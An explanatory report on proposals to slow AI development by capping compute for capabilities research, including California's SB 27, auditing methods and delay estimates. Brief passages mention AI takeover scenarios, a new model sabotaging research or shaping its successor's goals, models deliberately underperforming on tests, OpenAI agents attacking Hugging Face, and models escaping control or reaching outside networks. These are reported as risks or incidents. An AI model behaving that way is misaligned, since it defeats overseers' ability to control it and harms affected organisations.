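Other ways of pacing AI development also create an overhang. Under a cap on research compute, a company keeps chips it could return to research, and under a waiting period, it has a better model it isn't yet using. Larsen and colleagues still favor a perplexity limit, because the benefits of delay may outweigh the harm from a later burst of progress, and because governments or companies could raise the limit gradually. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

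## A proposal to cap the share of compute spent on capabilities research

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed slowing AI development by capping the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, meaning any work that makes its models more capable. Companies would first publish audited reports of their compute use, then shift chips from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of much faster progress driven by AI improving AI, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to set up something more lasting, such as an international agreement.

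Their example company changes like this:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | About 1% |
| Screening for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customers' share of compute rises by 32 percentage points, about 70% of the cut to capabilities research. The company keeps all its chips and could earn more from them in the short run, which makes a cap easier to accept than a pause that leaves chips idle.

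### How a company would count its compute

The count starts with Dean and Larsen's database, which logs the GPU-hours, chip type, time and person or account responsible for every job. Entries for research also list the code and datasets. Entries for inference list the model, the amount of text and whether any of it is used for training. They also include a transcript, unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep one.

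AI agents can also launch jobs, so each research entry identifies the agent that started the job and any jobs or agents that the job then started. An auditor could follow these links from a coding agent to a training run, even if nobody had described the agent's work as research.

The company then converts its different chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. The conversion ratio can change the share of compute attributed to research. Suppose a company does its research on 100,000 new chips and serves customers with 100,000 old ones. If a new chip counts as two old ones, research gets 67% of the compute. If it counts as three, research gets 75%. Both ratios could be reasonable, because a new chip's advantage depends on the job. Dean and Larsen would therefore require companies to publish the ratios they use.

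Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, would instead count FLOP, including those used in failed runs, and considers spending and chip-hours easier to manipulate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, object that California's bill for a similar cap counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. A developer could then choose the method and assign jobs to chips in whatever way makes its reported research share smallest. Developers with many kinds of chip would have the most room to do this.

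Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes running experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and using AI agents internally for any of these.

Finally, the company estimates how much of its compute is idle. Some chips are spares, some are out of service, and some sit in new racks that are not yet in use. Counting these chips raises the total, which lowers the share for research and every other use. In the example, research gets 19% of all the compute but 20.4% of the compute in use. A company that doubled its total by counting racks it had not yet switched on could halve its reported research share without cutting any experiments. Reporting idle compute separately would at least make this obvious.

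### Publishing and auditing the numbers

Dean and Larsen suggest a public report every two weeks. It would give the shares, the method, the estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to appear.

Outsiders can use this sample to do some checking themselves. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capabilities work, 30 random picks would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If only 2% did, one report would include such a project 45% of the time, and six reports, covering about three months, would include at least one 97% of the time. These odds assume readers can recognize capabilities work from a company's own description of it, which may be optimistic.

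Dean and Larsen want the reports to appear in documents where false statements can be punished. Companies could start with the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California law, and later move to financial disclosures or a regulation with real penalties. Executives could still lie, and staff could hide work from them, but a chief executive who is liable for the figures has a good reason to check them before they are published.

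An outside auditor would then verify each report. Lifland divides this job into confirming that the chips the auditor can see are doing what the company reported and that the company isn't using any others. As a rough cross-check, Calero suggests subtracting the compute used for inference from all the compute a company owns and comparing the remainder with the research compute it reported.

Dean and Larsen consider the basic procedure too weak to enforce a slowdown, because a cap gives companies a strong motive to understate their capabilities research. They claim that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. They worry most that companies will use compute outside their accounts or classify capabilities work as something else. Either can happen without a deliberate lie, as employees look for ways to meet a target.

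### How much delay the cap would cause

Going from 64% to 19% is a 3.4-fold cut in research compute. With the illustrative values e = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the slowdown formula gives

**N = 3.4^0.78 ≈ 2.6**

so progress would be about 2.6 times slower. A company that starts with a smaller research share would slow down less. Going from 50%, roughly OpenAI's share in 2025, to 19% would make progress about 2.1 times slower.

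The formula assumes that the company adds no chips with or without the cap. In practice, a cap on the share lets research compute grow with the company's total compute, which limits the delay. In Gan's economic model, for example, compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a company that cut research from 64% to 15% of its compute would regain its original research compute after about 12.6 months. From then on, its research compute would follow the same path as without the cap, about 12.6 months late, and the company would also have any methods and models it had developed in the meantime. The cap therefore couldn't delay the company by more than about 12.6 months, however slow its progress was in the first year.

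More generally, if a cap cuts research compute k-fold and the company's total compute grows g-fold a year,

longest possible delay in years = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

The table applies both formulas to a company that starts at 64%.

| Cap on research | Slowdown if no chips are added | Longest delay if compute grows fourfold a year | Longest delay if compute doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 times | 7 months | 13 months |
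| 20% | 2.5 times | 10 months | 20 months |
| 15% | 3.1 times | 13 months | 25 months |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 16 months | 32 months |
| 5% | 7.3 times | 22 months | 44 months |

Dean and Larsen's estimate of a year is plausible on these figures, though it is close to the maximum if compute keeps growing fourfold a year. The delay also depends on when the intelligence explosion would otherwise happen. If a company added no chips, a 15% cap would delay an advance that was about six months away by a year, but one that was two months away by only about four months. Lifland and colleagues' median forecasts for AI that can fully automate AI research all fall in 2027, the earliest in May. If they are right, even a cap that starts in January could come too late to gain a full year.

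A regulator could keep the cap from weakening by lowering the percentage as companies' total compute grows. If a company's compute quadrupled in a year, a 15% cap would have to fall below 4% to hold its research compute steady.

Auditing errors matter more as the cap gets stricter. Suppose a company reported using 19% of its compute for capabilities research but hid another 6%. The true share would be 25%, and progress would be 2.1 times slower rather than 2.6 times. With a 5% cap, the same amount of hidden research would more than double the company's research compute and reduce the slowdown from 7.3 times to 3.9 times.

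### Safety work, outside compute and customer data

The hardest part of the count is separating capabilities work from safety work. Training a model to admit when it doesn't know the answer makes it safer but also more useful, and its answers may make better training data. Dean and Larsen would count a project like this entirely as capabilities work, because they include anything that improves capabilities, whatever its purpose. This prevents companies from relabeling ordinary research as safety research, but it also makes some valuable safety projects compete with ordinary research for chips.

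Dean and Larsen admit they have no precise definition of capabilities research. They think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't get large gains in capability from compute it counts as something else. Calero proposes a similar test for less obvious cases, such as synthetic data or agents that work in a company's finance department. The compute would count as research if the company controls it and the results benefit its research.

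A company could also stay under its cap by having another firm do some of the work. If that firm used the company's models to produce training data or research results and then sold them back, the company's records would show the firm only as a paying customer. Lifland and colleagues worry that startups could do this under California's bill, since their research wouldn't count toward a large developer's cap. Because an auditor with full access to one company can't see what its suppliers do, the AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy any AI-generated data from outside. Calero would count a company's spending on outside AI services as part of its research. Dean and Larsen recommend that each report explicitly state that the company is not using outside compute in this way, so that a company that did so would at least be making a false statement.

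The third problem is that serving customers can improve the next model if the company trains on their conversations. Dean and Larsen add the compute used for those conversations to the research total, even if the company paraphrases them first. In their example, the research total falls from 66% to 20%. Customer use more than doubles while the part that feeds back into training roughly halves, so the company would have to train on a much smaller fraction of its conversations. The AI Futures Project's earlier plan would ban training on customer data. A ban may be easier to check than a proportion, but it would also take away a company's most direct way to learn about its models' mistakes.

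Auditors would have the least information about customers whose conversations the company doesn't keep. They could see which account had used the chips and for how long, but not what the chips had been used for.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project had earlier proposed minimums instead of a cap. Companies would have to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they make public. That would leave at most 5% for capabilities research.

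The publication requirement, credited to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, is meant to avoid arguments about what counts as safety. Companies would publish the results of all work done with the safety compute, and nearly all the code. A company could still use this compute to make its models more capable, but it would bear the whole cost and share the benefits with every competitor. Outsiders could also easily notice a flagrant violation.

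Too much openness could make the research less useful, though. Safety researchers often need to study a company's newest models, and the company might keep its best code and methods out of the experiments to prevent leaks. The AI Futures Project would allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for more. It would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies wasted it all on capabilities, and raise it to 25% once the system worked. Companies could also donate the compute to safety nonprofits.

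Some safety work would still improve capabilities. In its simulation, the AI Futures Project treats this as equivalent to spending another 5% of compute on capabilities research, for a total of 10%. For a company that started at 64%, the slowdown formula makes progress about 4.2 times slower, compared with 7.3 times if safety work didn't improve capabilities.

Idle chips complicate these minimums. If 7% of a company's compute is idle, as in Dean and Larsen's example, it can't use 70% for customers and 25% for safety, because the three add up to 102%. The percentages would have to apply to compute in use. A minimum for customers also assumes that a company can find enough of them. That assumption seems safe while chips are scarce, but if demand fell, the company might have to cut its prices or its research to comply. A cap on research would let it use the chips for something else.

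A minimum share of compute for safety research would stop managers from meeting a cap by cutting that research first. Unlike OpenAI's 20% pledge, a legal minimum with regular audits would also have to define the total compute the share is measured against and the period it covers.

A constant percentage, whether set as a cap or as minimums, gains most of its time early, while AI is still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would prefer to gain that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research. It therefore recommends that the government measure the capabilities of companies' internal models and adjust the percentages as the models improve. Companies might train models to do badly on the tests, but auditors could look for this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and by having AI review the company's research records.

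### An absolute cap with a tax below it

Calero would combine the absolute cap on a company's yearly research compute with a progressive tax on compute below the cap. Small companies would pay nothing, while larger ones would pay a higher rate on each additional block of compute, making research increasingly expensive as they approached the cap.

Suppose the cap is 1 billion GPU-hours a year and chips cost $2 per GPU-hour. A company pays no tax on the first 200 million hours, 25% on the next 400 million and 100% on the last 400 million. Using its whole allowance costs $3 billion instead of $2 billion, but each of the last 400 million hours costs $4, twice the untaxed price. The company would give up experiments worth less than $4 per GPU-hour. A cap alone wouldn't discourage those experiments unless the company had reached it.

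The tax would weaken over time. As methods and AI agents improve, an hour of research compute would become more valuable, so companies would pay the tax on more of it. Calero sees an advantage in this, because it releases some of the overhang gradually instead of all at once when a limit ends. To hold progress at a fixed speed, a government would have to keep raising the rate. It would also have to guess the right starting rate, whereas a cap sets the amount of compute directly but leaves the economic cost uncertain.

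Calero also considers tradable allowances, like those some governments use for carbon emissions, but finds them less suitable for AI. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, while a FLOP used by a frontier company may be more dangerous than one used by a startup. Companies could instead earn a higher cap by showing that they could manage faster progress safely. This would reward safety research with something companies value, but regulators would have to judge how convincing each company's argument was.

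The main advantage of an absolute cap over a percentage is that it doesn't loosen when a company buys more chips. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a strict version that would limit spending on research compute to zero or to 10% of a company's total compute spending at the end of 2026. If total spending grew fourfold in the following year, the 10% cap would equal 2.5% of the new total. For a delay of several years, a limit like this, or a percentage that falls on a schedule, looks much more promising than a constant percentage.

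### Caps compared with waiting periods

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) say they think caps on the research share are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, though they may well change their minds. Politics aside, they would use both, but if one were much easier to pass, they would support that one.

The two limits work well together because their effects peak at different times. A cap takes away chips on the first day and loosens as companies grow, while a waiting period slows progress more as AI speeds up research. In the AI Futures Project's simulation, a nine-month wait allows faster progress than the minimum shares at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones.

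A waiting period may also be easier for skeptics to accept. Someone who doubts that AI will greatly accelerate research should expect the policy to do little harm, since it would delay only a small speedup. Besides slowing progress, the wait would prevent a new model from immediately sabotaging the company's research or shaping its successor to share its goals. The public could also start using a model before the company used it for research, which would give governments and other institutions more time to respond.

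Waiting periods still require compute disclosures, because an auditor would have to confirm that the company wasn't using unreported chips to run the new model for research. Lifland points out that a company could also use another company's newer model, or have outsiders do research with its own new model and pass on the results. A cap has the same problems with hidden and outside compute, but a waiting period avoids some of the arguments about percentages and conversion ratios.

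Elifland and romeo also discuss a freeze, under which companies could never use models above a fixed level of capability for AI research. Under a waiting period, the permitted models improve every month, so the longer a freeze lasted, the more it would slow research by comparison. A freeze would also require a reliable measure of capability, whereas a waiting period requires only the date a model's training ended, though companies may argue about which changes restart the waiting period.

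### Limits tied to assessed risk

According to elifland and romeo, Hubinger prefers to block the internal use of dangerous models, mostly within a system of risk assessments. Lifland reports that Amodei also favors blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, but Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how this compares with compute caps. Such limits are attractive because they would stop only companies with dangerous models, and a company with a weak, harmless model could use all the chips it wanted.

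A cap would delay a dangerous model, but it wouldn't stop a company from building or using it. If capabilities research had been capped at 15% of compute at the end of 2025, OpenAI could still have used about 261,000 H100-equivalents for it, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 15 days.

The AI Futures Project described a possible risk limit. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work would cause a catastrophe in the coming period, and the government would require that chance to stay below, say, 1% a month. As an example, the group supposed that going from the automation of coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything would take 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Risk limits might reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. With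 three companies at 1% a month each, the combined risk reaches 40% in about 17 months. For comparison, the US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

Such a system would give companies better incentives than a compute cap. They could reduce their assessed risk by choosing designs whose reasoning people can read, monitoring their agents more closely, or withdrawing a model that misbehaved. None of these steps would give a company more freedom under a compute cap.

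Westover argues that nobody knows how to do the assessments well enough yet. There is currently no convincing way, even in theory, to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on loose judgments while under heavy pressure to let companies continue, and they would probably approve dangerous models. Companies would then carry on as before, but with official approval. Regulators could also favor some companies over others, which is harder with a limit that applies the same percentage to everyone.

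Even perfect assessments would miss some of the danger if they covered only the release or use of models, because a spy could steal a company's methods before it had built anything dangerous with them. Westover also thinks a promise to stop later is less credible to other companies and countries than slowing down now, and compares waiting to a driver who brakes only at the edge of a cliff and then finds that the brakes are weaker than expected.

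The AI Futures Project had called a risk limit the ideal system if done well, but warned that it would take longer to prepare and would be vulnerable to incompetence or abuse. Westover, writing on the same group's blog, mainly argues for limiting research first, developing better ways to assess risk in the meantime, and using them later to decide how fast to go. Waiting for reliable assessments before imposing any limit would make sense only if the present pace were safe enough, and Westover takes the security incidents of 2026 as evidence that it isn't.

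The weakness in Westover's position is that someone still has to judge the risk in order to choose the percentage and decide when to end the cap. A cap lets the government make that judgment occasionally and for the whole industry, instead of for every new model, so a mistake or a biased assessor does less damage. But it could also keep a company under a strict limit long after that company had made its work safe.

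### Should chips for safety come from customers or from research?

Dean and Larsen would take compute from capabilities research and give most of it to customers. Gan asks whether additional safety research should instead use chips that now serve customers. In Gan's model, a company starts by using 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Progress from AI that automates coding to AI that dominates top experts takes 18 months at full speed. The regulator tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe without reducing service to customers by more than a fixed amount or delaying any advance by more than 12 months.

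Some of the risk builds up every month that people use a powerful model, and some comes from each increase in capability, however long that increase takes. Slower capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to the monthly risk. Safety knowledge, once gained, reduces both kinds of risk.

The probability of a catastrophe, P, depends on the total hazard H, which is the sum of these risks over the whole period:

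P = 1 − e^(−H)

In the main case, P is 75% at full speed. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, with more of the reduction near the beginning, and the company uses the freed chips for safety research, P falls to 51%. If P starts at 25% instead, it falls to 14%. In both cases, the extra safety research cuts the total hazard roughly in half. Advances still arrive on their original dates, and the result is within one percentage point of the best plan Gan tested that also takes compute from capabilities research.

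These probabilities follow from assumptions about how dangerous AI is and how well safety research works. Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project's example. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), also uses that example's 40% figure for a system of risk limits, and models the system as an initial 12-month pause during which the company's compute doesn't grow. The numbers are useful for comparing policies within the model, but they aren't forecasts.

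Whether customers or researchers should give up chips for safety depends on what happens after the 18 months, when Gan assumes that capabilities research ends. If all the research chips can then go to customers, customers' share of compute jumps from 45% to 95%. Slower research would postpone that jump, so customers would lose more from the delay than from giving up some chips now. If the chips aren't suitable for serving customers, customers' share stays at 45% and they lose much less from a delay. Customers lose less by giving up the chips themselves if their later share would be above 63.5%. Below that, capabilities research should contribute as well.

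Other assumptions can move this dividing line or reverse the answer. If customers have already given up a lot, each further chip is worth more to them. When the limit on lost services triples to 34.5%, the line rises above 100%, so research is the better source of chips whatever happens to those chips later. Research is also the better source if it starts with more than about 64% of the compute, because each chip then contributes less to progress. Dean and Larsen's example company is at about that share. Gan cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that the chips should come from research in that case.

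The assumption that capabilities research ends is also questionable, because a company whose AI had just overtaken top experts would have strong reasons to continue. If it did, its research chips would never become available to customers, which would probably strengthen the case for taking compute from research.

In Gan's model, losing chips also slows research less than in the slowdown formula. Speed varies with the square root of research compute, so a 3.4-fold cut makes progress 1.8 times slower at a given level of capability, instead of 2.6. A cap on research therefore delays progress less, but each chip moved to safety research also reduces the delay by less.

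Gan finds that a government would lose little by fixing the shares before anyone knows how productive safety research will be, unless that research also makes models more capable. The loss then depends on how large that effect is, and a regulator who learned its size could choose better shares.

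## California's bill to cap research compute

A bill in the California legislature would cap the share of compute that the largest AI companies can use for research, starting on April 1, 2027. State senator Josh Becker introduced the bill, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7, 2026. It would also make companies wait before using a new model to help with AI research, and it would let a state agency set further limits. The bill doesn't yet give a percentage for the cap or a length for the wait, so nobody can say how much it would slow development.

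California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is sponsoring the bill with two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. Lifland and colleagues, who have analyzed the bill in detail, support it and have advised the Secure AI Project on it. They think it might gain a year or so, though they call that estimate quite optimistic. They also point out several gaps in the bill that could make the gain much smaller.

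### Who would have to comply

At the launch, Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs but didn't name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The bill defines the companies by size instead. A company is a "very large frontier developer" if it meets two conditions:

- It spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay.
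- It has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The number of companies covered could therefore change from year to year. Anthropic would probably qualify easily, since Epoch AI estimates that it spent about $4.1 billion on research compute alone in 2025. But only research on models above 10²⁵ FLOP counts toward the $1 billion threshold. A company that spent $1.5 billion on research, $600 million of it on smaller models, would fall $100 million short. Lifland and colleagues worry that companies could avoid the cap cheaply by arranging their research this way.

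### What the bill would limit

The cap applies to compute for frontier AI research, including training runs, experiments and AI agents that help with the research. The waiting period applies to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. While it lasts, a company may train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security. The company may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to make important improvements to its training methods. Two weeks before Becker introduced the bill, Elifland and romeo recommended combining these two kinds of limit.

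The wait starts when the company last changed the model's weights. Suppose the wait is 60 days, and a company finishes a model on May 1 and makes a small improvement on May 31. The company can use a saved copy of the first version for research from June 30 but must wait until July 30 to use the improved one. A company can't avoid the wait by dividing a large advance into many small ones, as it could under Amodei's proposal to cover only significantly more capable models.

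Lifland and colleagues like this definition but think it may be too vague to enforce. For example, an engineer might ask a new model to fix a fault in software that both customers and researchers use, and it's unclear whether that would count as automating research.

Companies would also publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities, how they divide their compute, and staff surveys about how much AI speeds up their work. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, they would list compute for risk mitigation, research and customer service separately.

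The Governor's Office of Emergency Services would be the regulator. Some descriptions of the bill suggest that this office would decide whether to impose a cap at all. Lifland and colleagues read the bill as imposing the cap and the waiting period directly, starting in April, and giving the office wider powers in July 2027. Those powers would let it slow AI progress in other ways or require a minimum share of compute for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, thinks they might extend to absolute limits on capabilities.

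Focal News reports that the office would review and adjust the cap and the wait every quarter. These adjustments could keep the cap from loosening as companies add chips. If a company's total compute grew fourfold in a year, a 20% cap would have to fall to about 14%, 10%, 7% and then 5% at successive reviews to hold research compute steady.

The office might struggle to make reductions that large on schedule. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, a summary prepared with AI assistance, reports that the office would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options before imposing limits. If these requirements also apply to quarterly adjustments, the cap could loosen while the office completed these steps.

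### Two companies near the cap

Suppose the legislature chooses a cap of 20%, and two companies each have 500,000 H100-equivalents. One uses 105,000 of them (21%) for research, and the other uses 95,000 (19%).

The first company is over the cap. It could move 5,000 chips from research to serving customers, which would slow its progress by only about 4% according to the slowdown formula. It could also keep all its research chips and add 25,000 chips for customers, since its 105,000 research chips would then be 20% of 525,000. The second company is within the cap and could add 5,000 chips to its research.

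The bill would matter far more to a company that started with 64% of its chips on research, as in Dean and Larsen's example. With 500,000 chips, that company would have to cut its research from 320,000 chips to 100,000, which would slow its progress by a factor of about 2.5 if it added no chips.

The penalties would also affect these companies very differently. A court could order a company to comply and fine it up to $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of its global annual revenue, whichever is greater. The bill also leaves this percentage blank. Only the attorney general could bring a case, and there are no criminal penalties.

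At $2 per GPU-hour, renting the first company's 5,000 excess chips costs $240,000 a day, so a $1 million fine would be a strong deterrent. If the company at 64% ignored the cap, its 220,000 excess chips would cost about $10.6 million a day, and a single $1 million fine would add less than a tenth to that. A fine based on revenue could be much larger. For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, even 0.1% would be $30 million a day. Unless courts counted many violations at once, deterring the largest companies would depend mainly on the missing revenue percentage and on court orders.

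### The exemption for smaller models

Lifland and colleagues' main objection to the design is that the waiting period and the cap cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could immediately use a new model below that threshold for research. Lifland and colleagues think algorithmic progress is probably already fast enough for such a model to outperform older, larger models that have completed a waiting period of several months.

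Whether they are right depends on the rate of progress. Suppose the older model used 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the exemption. A new model at the limit can match it once methods have become ten times as efficient:

years needed = ln(10) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a new 10²⁵ model to match an older 10²⁶ model |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months |
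| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

The first two rates are the usual estimate and Epoch AI's best guess. The last two are the ends of the range in MIRI's study of recent models. Lifland and colleagues' objection to a wait of several months therefore holds only if the rate is near MIRI's, or even faster if the older model was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

The exemption matters less if the wait is short. If the legislature chose 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposed for a law, companies would usually do better with their slightly older large models than with new models below the limit. But the exemption reduces what a longer wait can achieve. If methods improve 16-fold a year, extending the wait from 10 months to 20 would add little, because companies could switch to the new, exempt models.

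These smaller models are also cheap for a large developer to train. At 30% of an H100's peak speed and $2 per GPU-hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $19 million, so a billion dollars would pay for more than 50 such runs.

The effect on the cap could be more serious. If research with smaller models doesn't count toward the cap, a company could run experiments and research agents on those models without limit. Most of the innovations in Barnett's catalog came from experiments that used less than 10²³ FLOP in total, a hundredth of the exemption. In the extreme case, only final training runs would count. Final runs accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, so a company that used 64% of its compute for research might report about 6%.

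The company would still need large training runs, which would count, to get the full benefit of many methods. Even so, the bill would then work more like a limit on large runs than a cap on research. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. Removing it from the definition of covered work would not have to affect small companies, because the $1 billion spending test could still exclude them.

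### Counting operations and outsourcing research

The bill measures compute in operations but lets each company choose how to count them. That choice could make a large difference even if the company reported every job truthfully. Many AI chips can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, because shorter numbers take less work to process.

Suppose a company spends 30% of its chip-hours on research, using 16-bit numbers, and the rest on customers, using 8-bit numbers. If all its chips run at the same fraction of their peak speed, the research share of operations is

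0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 2) = 17.6%

Under a 20% cap, the company would comply with the law if it counted operations but break it if it counted chip-hours. Requiring all companies to use the same method would remove this choice, although any single method would favor some companies over others.

A company could also have startups do the research, which wouldn't count toward its cap. Lifland and colleagues point out that startups also wouldn't have to wait before using a new model for research, as its developer would. The ban on using a new model's output to improve training methods might stop the developer from using the startup's results directly, but it would be harder to apply if the startup turned them into a product or the developer bought the startup.

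### Eighteen months without required verification

White explains in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that independent evaluators would verify the monthly reports. But the bill doesn't require this until October 1, 2028, a year and a half after the cap begins. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit the companies itself.

By the time verification starts, a constant cap could have lost most of its effect. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, a company that cut research from 64% to 15% of its compute will be back to its original amount of research compute about five months earlier. The cap would therefore depend on companies' own figures during the period when its supporters expect it to matter most.

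A false report would still carry some risk, because the attorney general could sue and employees could expose it. Honest mistakes and generous classifications would be harder to detect. The lack of audits also weakens the case for a strict percentage cap, because hidden research would matter more under one.

Qualified auditors may be available well before October 2028. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that California passed a separate measure, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Those auditors could already be checking compute figures by October 2028 if companies or the state asked them to.

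Becker said the sponsors were still determining how much independent evaluation would cost. As a guide, Stan reports that METR's investigation of the summer's attack on the AI company Hugging Face cost $400,000 in AI use alone. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, provided the credits. Regular verification would need funding that didn't make auditors dependent on the companies they were checking.

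Lifland and colleagues' more basic worry is that the cap may start too late. The legislature begins work in earnest on January 4, less than three months before the proposed start. An ordinary California law takes effect no earlier than the January after it passes, so an April start would require an urgency measure, which needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. If the bill passed as an ordinary law in 2027, the cap would begin in 2028, after the date when Lifland and colleagues expect AI to automate AI research.

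### Arguments for and against the bill

Becker argues that competition is pushing companies past their own safety checks, and says people at AI companies have told him how "terrified" they are. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the launch, said companies were neglecting basic safety practices because none was willing to fall behind. A limit on all the leading companies would help reduce this pressure, since a company that took more time for safety would lose less ground to its rivals.

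Bonta's office sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company failed to secure and monitor the models that broke into Hugging Face. Focal News reports that OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they gained access to outside networks.

Mowshowitz supports SB 27 despite thinking it might work badly. A year earlier, he would not have endorsed a similar bill, because he feared the state would apply it clumsily or too aggressively. He now thinks recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a more capable successor, could be less than a year away, and that this justifies the risk. His argument is much weaker for someone who expects AI to speed up research gradually, because the state would then have time to test its reporting rules before imposing limits.

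Some employees of the companies that the bill would restrict also like it, though their statements don't commit their employers. Mowshowitz reports support from Jason Wolfe and enthusiasm from Leo Gao, both of OpenAI, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the California bills urgent and hoped Google would support them. Another AI researcher, known as Roon, had mixed feelings about SB 27 because of its caps on the share of compute.

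One objection to a percentage cap is that it favors companies with many customers. Under a 20% cap, a company with two million chips could use 400,000 for research, while one with 500,000 could use only 100,000, even if the smaller company managed its models more safely. The smaller company could match the larger one's research compute only by building a much larger customer business. An absolute cap would treat the two more equally, but it would constrain the larger company more.

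Critics often complain that AI rules protect the largest companies from competition. Mowshowitz replies that the important restrictions in SB 27 apply only to frontier companies and would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. That is true compared with startups, but among the covered companies, the percentage cap could still help those with the most customers.

Microsoft also wants legal limits, but its published proposals focus more on dangerous capabilities than on how companies divide their chips. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, wrote that governments would need to "define the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027. According to Newsweek, a Microsoft white paper recommends government evaluations, legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, and, for autonomous AI research, safeguards that increase in stages. These measures would depend on the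 kind of risk assessment that Westover thinks nobody can yet do reliably.

President Trump's argument that the US must stay ahead of China also applies to the bill. California can't impose the same cap on research in China, so the bill would reduce the American companies' lead. Whether a year of delay is worth that loss depends partly on the size of the lead and on whether the US would use the year to negotiate or improve safety. Lifland and colleagues support the bill largely because they hope the US would do both.

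Polls suggest many voters would be sympathetic. Josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites an October survey by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought its pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. The question didn't mention compute caps, their costs or competition with China, so the result is weak evidence of how much support this bill has.

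SB 27 partly addresses Leicht's complaint in November that nobody knew what pacing meant. It names the limits, the regulator and the companies, but legislators have yet to fill in the cap's percentage. A 5% cap would slow companies far more than a 30% cap, so for now supporters can promise a long delay while opponents warn of a near-halt. Someone who, like Leicht, opposes a pause but expects some form of pacing could reasonably support a loose cap and oppose a strict one.

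Mowshowitz reports that SB 11 would go further than Becker's bill and impose an outright moratorium. This is presumably the temporary moratorium on self-improving AI that KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes as part of a package introduced on the same day. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would place state-assigned evaluators at large developers and let the Office of Emergency Services order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. If both AB 1 and SB 27 passed, those evaluators might notice unreported research before formal verification began.

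Any bill that passed in 2027 would go to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, whom Adler urged to prioritize SB 27. Mowshowitz notes that SB 27 and AB 1 follow recommendations from outgoing Governor Gavin Newsom's administration and in places go beyond them.

### Federal preemption and the bills in Congress

Congress could override SB 27 before it had much effect. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would block state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development, and the block would last three years from the act's passage. Newsweek reports that the draft could conflict with some of California's proposed rules. The cap on research compute looks like a clear example of such a conflict. If Congress enacted the draft in mid-2027, California's cap might apply for only a few months and couldn't return until mid-2030.

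Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September Senate draft that would have overridden state AI laws, but also imposed a duty of care on companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. By early December, none of the three major bills compared by Hashim and colleagues would override stronger state laws, which they call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

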